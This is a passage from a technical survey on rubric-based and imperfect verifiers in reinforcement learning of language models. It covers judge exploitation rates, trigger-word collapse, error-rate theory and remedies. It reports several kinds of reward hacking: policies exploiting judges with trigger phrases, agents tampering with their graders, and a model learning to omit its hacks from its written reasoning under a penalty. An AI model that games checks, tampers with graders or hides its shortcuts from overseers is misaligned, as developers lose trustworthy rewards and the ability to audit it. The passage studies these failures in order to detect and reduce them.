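A graded rubric can also break ties. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. The rubric's four criteria, such as keeping the important names, came from experts at the investment company Vanguard, who graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The reward combines a judge's score on these criteria with a measure of how well the rewritten query finds the answer. With this reward, 44% of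 GRPO groups were free of complete ties, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The share of relevant results in the top three improved much less, by up to 6%, so breaking many of those ties may have contributed little to training.

### Rubrics that change during training

Long research reports are harder to write a rubric for, because the writer does not know what the policy will find or which bad habits it will develop. Shao and colleagues let the rubric change as training goes on. Their agent, DR Tulu, has 8 billion parameters and writes reports with citations. The method works as follows:

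1. **Write permanent criteria.** Before training, the system searches the web for the question, and a language model writes criteria based on the results.
2. **Collect reports.** At each training step, the policy searches and writes several reports on the question.
3. **Add new criteria.** A language model reads the reports, the search results behind them and the current rubric. It writes positive criteria for useful points that the rubric lacks, and negative ones for faults.
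4. **Score and update.** A judge gives each final report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy. Small additional rewards cover format, searching and citations.
5. **Prune.** The system removes added criteria on which all reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps a fixed number with the largest standard deviation.

The rubric can change between steps because GRPO only compares reports from the same step. Pruning a criterion on which all reports score the same does not change the advantages at that step. But a negative criterion that works will eventually be pruned, because all reports score the same on it once none shows the fault. If the fault returns, the language model has to detect it again.

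Searching makes the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues measured the share of concrete criteria, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" rather than "The response should discuss benchmarks". It was 22% for criteria that a model wrote from memory, 56% for the permanent criteria and 52% for the ones added later. A vague criterion is easier to satisfy with a passing mention or an invented fact.

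In one test, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. Some reports unexpectedly contained Python code. The changing rubric soon included a criterion against irrelevant code, and fewer reports then contained code. With a fixed rubric written from memory, the number of reports with code did not fall in the same way. Other negative criteria penalize attempts to exploit the reward, such as copying search results word for word to get a better citation score.

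Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's scores by 4.4 to 14.5 points on four benchmarks of long answers, compared with the same model after fine-tuning. The resulting model beat the best open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters by at least 2.8 points on each benchmark. These gains come from the whole reward, including the permanent criteria and the citation reward, so they do not show how much changing the rubric helped. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also changes its rubrics during training, through "adversarial co-evolution", the term used in its title.

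### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. In May 2026 they reported four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. The runs differed only in the prompts and the training verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run.

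A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's replies with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Every 25 training steps, the researchers used 300 test prompts to find criteria that the verifier credited now but not at the previous check. They define the *exploitation rate* as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

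The table also gives each verifier's accuracy before training, compared with a majority of the panel.

| Prompts | Verifier | Agrees with panel (%) | Wrongly credits (%) | Exploitation rate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21 |
| Science | Weak | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Science | Strong | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28 |

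With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two scores rose together and the exploitation rate did not trend upward. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern in medicine with the weak verifier. They reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

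The starting rates are high partly because they count criteria that switch from fail to pass between one check and the next, and a verifier that makes random mistakes will sometimes produce such switches. The rise in these rates during training is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than their level.

The panel also makes mistakes. Tested against about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science judgments by human experts, the panel models scored 79 to 81 on a measure that averages accuracy on passes and fails, and the strong verifier scored 80. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be good replies that the panel misjudged, although requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes this less likely.

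HealthBench provides a separate check, with a different judge and rubrics that the policy never trained on. The weak-verifier run peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. It still ended above where it started, but its score declined over more than half of the training. The strong-verifier run reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### Three kinds of grading failure

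The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits and then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here are invented, from the wool jumper:

| Failure | Share (%) | Criterion | Reply that gets undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0 | Says to blot the stain and to test the cleaner first | "Blot the stain." |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6 | Warns that hot water can shrink wool | "Use cool water." |
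| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4 | Recommends a detergent made for wool | "Use a suitable cleaning product." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the replies that judges already graded wrongly, rather than finding a new way to exploit them.

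Better instructions alone may not fix this. The grading prompt already told the verifier to reject a criterion unless the reply met every part of it, yet the largest single problem was that the verifier accepted criteria with parts missing. Making each part a separate criterion would remove that failure, because the verifier would judge each part on its own, but it would not help with loose matches.

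### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Three large models are expensive to run at every check, and the training reward gives no warning because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten replies. They then measure how probable the policy finds each reply with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

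Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the first average to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means that the policy, given only the user's question, tends to write what it would write if it were also given the rubric.

In all four runs, this *self-internalization gap* correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, as the panel's score did, and a developer could stop training at that point.

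The signal works because the policy writes well when given the rubric. Before any training, the medical model met 75% of the criteria by weight with the rubric in its prompt. Without the rubric, no trained policy came within 45 points of its score with the rubric. Many criteria state the facts that a reply should contain, so doing well with the rubric does not mean that the model could already supply those facts without it. The evidence for the signal comes from one training run per setting, so the signal needs testing elsewhere.

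### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare replies from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

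The rubric-free judges also scored both replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not remove it. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even with the strong verifier, the rubric-free judges preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

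The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. In a sample of 500 prompts, these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to leave out carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but can't list every mistake it might make. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind of criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. With the strong verifier, medical replies became 2.8 times as long and made more claims, including more wrong ones.

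The evidence for this cause is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with more negative criteria to see whether quality recovered. They also instructed the rubric-free judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes what training had encouraged. The same trained model scored higher than the untrained one on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, but those rubrics also give most of their weight (76.1%) to things a reply should contain. The human experts in the study graded single criteria and not whole replies, so their grades don't show which result is right.

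### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step to make shortcuts less reliable. All replies to a prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra judge calls.

Dropout does not change which replies get higher rewards on average, because every criterion disappears equally often. It does add noise, mostly to the rewards of replies that depend on one criterion. Suppose one reply leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of disappearing, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first reply's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of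 only 1.6. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows down learning from narrow shortcuts, but they present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the trained models' responses to other prompts. The table gives results for the 8B model. *Overclaimed* criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini marks as met and Claude marks as unmet.

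| Test | Criteria dropped | Best Claude score (%) | Average, steps 400–600 (%) | Overclaimed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the run with 50% dropout fell 16.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, far above the later average with dropout. Finding the peak normally takes a stronger judge, but the self-internalization gap might give most of the benefit of stopping there without one.

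At 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below the ordinary run's, probably because too few criteria remained to describe a good answer. Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria test nearly the same thing, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A version that groups similar criteria and drops them together did better in both subjects and at every model size.

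The researchers also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the replies differ. It scored 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2% of ordinary training, and had more overclaimed criteria. DR Tulu also keeps the criteria with the most variation, so it may have the same problem. Unlike POW3R, it can write a new negative criterion when the policy starts to exploit an old one, but no experiment compares the two.

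Dropout is meant to stop a policy from exploiting a fixed rubric, and the results support using it for that. It cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Claude's scores also come from rubrics, so they do not show whether dropout would change the verdicts of judges that do not use one.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for missing and vague criteria before the policy can exploit them. It starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the request alone. An attacker model then tries to write a bad reply that still passes. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France, and the reply gives Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the reply gets full marks.

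The attack counts only if the verifier gives full marks and a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds. Each criterion has to test one thing and state the facts needed to judge it, which should also reduce grading failures caused by compound and vague criteria.

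The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in one go identified the better reply 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one set of prompts, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described a possible fault without writing a reply that contained it, and 72.8% when it wrote a passing reply with no deliberate fault.

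Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With them, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for rubrics written in one go. The adjustment matters because Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training makes replies longer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their results "indirect evidence" against reward hacking, since they did not track undeserved credit during training or test whether judges without rubrics came to rate the trained policy lower.

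In the Paris example, a new criterion about the continent catches only that error, and the next reply could get the population wrong. A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" would cover both, but the judge would have to find the errors itself. The method also relies on a model to confirm each fault, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

Adding a rubric-free overall score to the reward, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* does, could penalize faults that no criterion mentions. But that method gives the overall score less weight later in training, when Mahmoud and colleagues found the longest replies and the most wrong claims. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* did not test a constant or rising weight.

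## How verifier errors change training

Every kind of verifier described so far, from exact match to rubric judges, makes mistakes. Some mistakes only slow training, while others teach the policy to give wrong answers. The error rate alone does not determine which happens.

### From error rates to expected reward

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a fixed false-positive rate and rejects right answers at a fixed false-negative rate, whatever the answers contain. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected rewards are:

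- right answer: 1 − false-negative rate
- wrong answer: false-positive rate

The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts answers at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so any reward that right and wrong answers earn equally cancels out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the share of wrong answers to a prompt and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of their model gives

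rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

The sign of J sets the direction:

- **J above 0:** wrong answers become rarer. Errors slow this down, but with enough training accuracy approaches the level that a perfect verifier would give.
- **J equal to 0:** rewards have no consistent direction, so accuracy only drifts.
- **J below 0:** wrong answers become more common until they take over.

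The prediction for positive J has two limits. If the policy never produces a right answer, *p* is 1 and the rate of change is zero. If training includes GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from an earlier model, accuracy settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so verifier errors lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

### Five constraints with imperfect checks

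Take a trip plan with five constraints and an all-or-nothing reward. Each check wrongly rejects a constraint that the plan meets 5% of the time, and wrongly accepts one that it breaks 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chances of passing all five checks are:

| Plan | Calculation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five constraints | 0.95⁵ | 77% |
| Breaks one | 0.95⁴ × 0.20 | 16% |
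| Breaks two | 0.95³ × 0.20² | 3% |

The verifier passes a right plan with probability 0.77 and a plan with one broken constraint with probability 0.16, so J is 0.77 − 0.16 = 0.61. If two plans in a group of eight are right and the other six each break one constraint, about 1.5 right plans and 1.0 wrong plans pass on average. Roughly two in five of the passing plans are wrong, but right plans still receive a higher reward on average. In a large group with the same mix, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong plans is 1.31, compared with 2.31 for a perfect verifier, so each step moves the policy a little more than half as far as it would with a perfect verifier.

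Longer lists of constraints make this worse, because a correct plan has more chances to be wrongly rejected. With *n* constraints, J is 0.75 × 0.95^(*n* − 1), which is 0.47 for ten constraints and 0.28 for twenty. J never reaches zero, so the theory predicts nothing worse than slow learning.

That prediction depends on the errors being independent of the plan's wording. Suppose one constraint is a quiet hotel, and a judge model accepts any hotel described in the plan as "peaceful". If 20% of the plans with noisy hotels happen to use the word, an audit will show the same 20% false-positive rate as before. But the policy can learn to write "peaceful" in every plan. A plan with a noisy hotel then passes 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, as often as one with a quiet hotel, and J for that mistake falls to zero.

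A verifier error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on another property of the answer, such as a particular word or format. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Experiments with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of them.

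| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and fell when J was negative. The prediction that a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one ("rate, not fate") remains untested because the runs were too short.

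The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because false positives and false negatives affect σ differently. For a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, because accepting most wrong answers makes the rewards much more variable. Small groups reduce the difference, because a verifier that rejects most right answers leaves many groups of eight with no passes.

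The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the formula implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and get zero reward even if they were heading toward a correct solution. These extra false negatives would push J further down.

The pattern of random errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarding the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns, drawing new errors each time a prompt came up. The table gives the final reward on 90 other problems, scored without errors. The untrained model scored 0.487.

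| What each error flips | Runs | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.884 |
| Every result for every rollout in a group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test for every rollout in a group | 2 | 0.881 |
| Every test for one rollout | 2 | 0.863 |
| One test for one rollout | 2 | 0.852 |

When an error flips every result in a group, every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as *p* is below one half. Errors in single rollouts change the ranking within the group. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group of eight wrong answers should produce no update, and it still produces none if all eight results are flipped. If only one is flipped, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With a 10% error rate per rollout, at least one flip occurs in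 57% of such groups.

The loss from whole-group errors, averaged over two late evaluations, was under 1 percentage point at error rates up to 20%, and 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate loss. At an error rate of 50%, where J is zero, the best reward averaged 0.599, still above the untrained model. The errors did not affect a separate penalty for leaving out the code block, and the policy continued to learn the right format from that penalty.

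The paper's title describes the results with these random errors better than the results with real judge models. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, although both judges accepted over 90% of correct results. In the run with the smaller judge, the true reward peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. This suggests that the policy learned to exploit the judge, but there was only one run per judge, and the researchers did not identify what the policy exploited.

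### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and measured accuracy on a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3 (%) | OLMo3 (%) |
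|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Randomly rejects half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Randomly accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

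Two training runs of a Qwen3 model differed only in one trigger word. Accuracy reached 85.6% in one run and fell from 20.6% to 0.6% in the other.

J does not predict this collapse. The verifier with the "python" trigger never rejects a right answer, so its J is 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot fall below zero. In Rad and colleagues' theory, accuracy should then at worst stop improving. But the theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas here a wrong answer passed if and only if it contained the trigger.

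The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned the behavior that goes with each word. After "Certainly!", a model usually worked through the sum normally. With "python", it wrote Python-like code that was never run, then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with correct rewards. If two of the eight answers in a group are right, a word that appears in both of them and in one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96. A word that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

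They then used 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases correlated with good answers spread through the policy's outputs until nearly everything passed the verifier and learning plateaued. Frequent phrases correlated with bad answers led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model repeated its instructions without solving anything. Rare phrases correlated with bad answers tended to disappear, because the policy learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrases.

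The effect of an error therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. The effect also depends on how consistently the error occurs. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the two main models did not exploit it and ended close to normal accuracy.

A verifier with a lower error rate can produce worse models. Training plateaued with a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Halving its tolerance so that it accepted near misses on only one side reduced its errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

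Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, since a policy can learn to avoid whatever causes them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

### Why the conclusions seem to conflict

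In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from verifier errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that the policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse.

Some systematic errors are not exploitable, and their effects vary. In one study in the review, incomplete test suites raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. Even after 800 steps, the policy did not produce more wrong programs that passed the tests. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. This lowered scores on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. That study has "destructive" in its title, while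 a study of random flips found that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. The two results are compatible because the wrong references reward answers the model is already inclined to give, while random flips do not favour any particular answer.

Training settings explain other differences. One group found that random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points. Its runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and no cap on how far one update could change a probability. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the drift penalty alone can lower final accuracy. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.

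The base model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards, for which J is zero, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a test problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about whether this accounts for the gain, and Gupta and Joshi leave the question open. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far the reported tolerance for noise applies to other models.

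The review also describes a disagreement that the evidence no longer supports. It cites Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prefer high-precision verifiers, but the revised paper withdraws that advice because swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates in its test has essentially no effect on the advantages GRPO calculates.

### Typical errors by type of verifier

Each common type of verifier tends to err in one direction, with exceptions. The figures here come from studies in Gupta and Joshi's review.

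| Verifier | Usual error | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Rejects right answers | On a maths test, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones | One set-up accepts answers that are off by one if the reference is 10,000 or more |
| Test suite | Accepts wrong programs | For 28.5% of sampled software tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed but was known to be wrong | Extra tests written by a language model were faulty 61.9% of the time and rejected the correct patch |
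| Judge model | Accepts wrong answers | On the same maths test, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones | A maths reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones |

On that maths test, J was 0.90 for the answer matcher and 0.50 for the judge model. Matchers do worse when answers can take many forms. They accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Settings also matter. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

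Judge models' errors are more dangerous than J indicates, because a policy can often trigger them. Some judges approve a reply that contains only a colon or a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. Such replies raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6%. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. These replies met no conditions, unlike the compliant but contentless answers that format checks can reward.

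Even a formal proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

### Why a fixed audit goes out of date

A developer might check a verifier by having people grade a few hundred answers from the untrained policy, but training then changes the answers. In the experiment with near misses, the verifier's false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, although the verifier had not changed.

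Errors can increase even without a trigger. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong solutions caught fell from 68% for a weak generator to 17% for a strong one. If the verifier accepted 90% of right solutions from both, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. An audit on the weak generator's answers would then make the verifier look useful, even though it would be barely better than guessing on the strong generator's answers.

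This comparison used different models rather than one model at different stages of training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline during reinforcement learning as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. Direct evidence is stronger for rewards without a supplied reference answer. In one run that used the group's most common answer as the reference, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

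An audit on new outputs can also mislead if it reports only precision. Precision depends on how many of the policy's answers are right, so it can rise or fall as the policy improves or worsens, even if the verifier hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false-positive and false-negative rates separately on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking an independent, more reliable score alongside the training reward.

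### When an agent can reach its grader

An agent that can run commands or edit files may be able to access the program that grades it, or the data that program uses. It can then raise its reward by tampering with the grader instead of doing the task. The grader's original error rates no longer apply after the tampering, because any answer can pass.

By the end of one experiment in the review, a small model tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and properly solved only 1.2% of the problems. Early attempts at tampering can fail and become rarer before the policy finds a way that works, so a period with little tampering does not prove that training is safe. Models learned to tamper most easily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward, though many never learned to do it. In another study, reinforcement learning alone led to tampering in two of eight models.

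Models can also learn to tamper from their training data. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the models began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a verifier can search this text for signs of a shortcut. Penalizing those signs creates an error the policy can exploit, because it can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of the written reasoning.

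Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

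If the solution features fairly measure the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Most of the apparent improvement in the reasoning would then have come from the model not mentioning its hacks. In a similar run where the reward no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

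Penalizing what a policy writes in its reasoning affects auditing as well as training. Reading that reasoning is often the easiest way for a developer to discover that the policy is exploiting a verifier, and the penalty makes this evidence less reliable.

### Which remedies work against which errors

If the error rates are known and the errors are random, a formula can correct the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate)/J

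In the five-constraint example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.163)/0.611 = 1.37 and a fail becomes −0.27. The expected corrected reward is exactly 1 for a right plan and 0 for a plan with one broken constraint. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also amplifies chance variation when J is small. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 6.7 points with real verifiers. A related correction failed when the wrong references were the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either kind against an exploitable false positive.

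One way to reduce an answer matcher's false negatives is to have a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck only the answers the matcher rejects. In one study, this improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The second model may introduce false positives of its own, but the study did not report how many. In another study, replacing the matcher with a much more accurate model yielded a gain of only 0.8 points, so a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how much it helps training.

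The best remedy for wrong references and weak tests is to fix the references and tests themselves. When references were based on a model's own mistakes, only rechecking them worked. In one dataset, repairing the 18 worst of the incomplete test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

Exploitable judges are harder to fix. One group searched for short strings that fooled its judge, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses caused by false positives recurred. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

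The remedy for tampering is to separate the agent from the grader. In one benchmark, stricter environments reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate, but the benchmark tested finished models, not the effect on training.

Occasional access to a reliable verifier helps with several kinds of error. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they needed it on every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Every answer then passed the faulty verifier, so it gave no signal and all further learning came from the steps with the perfect one.

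## Tasks where checking is as costly as answering

Occasional access to a perfect verifier can limit the damage from a faulty one, but for some tasks nobody can build such a verifier at a reasonable price. Equal costs are not a problem in themselves. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes as much work as calculating it, but a computer can do both in an instant. The difficulty comes when checking takes a lot of work, or when no amount of work settles the question. There are five main causes:

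| Cause | Example | What a full check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | "List every company that meets these conditions" | A second search for companies that the list omits |
| Absence | "No such study exists" | A search everywhere the study could be |
| Length | A report with 200 factual claims | A source for each claim |
| Delay | "This new diet improves health" | Years of results |
| Taste | "This is the better short story" | Agreement on what makes a story good |

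### Missing items in a list

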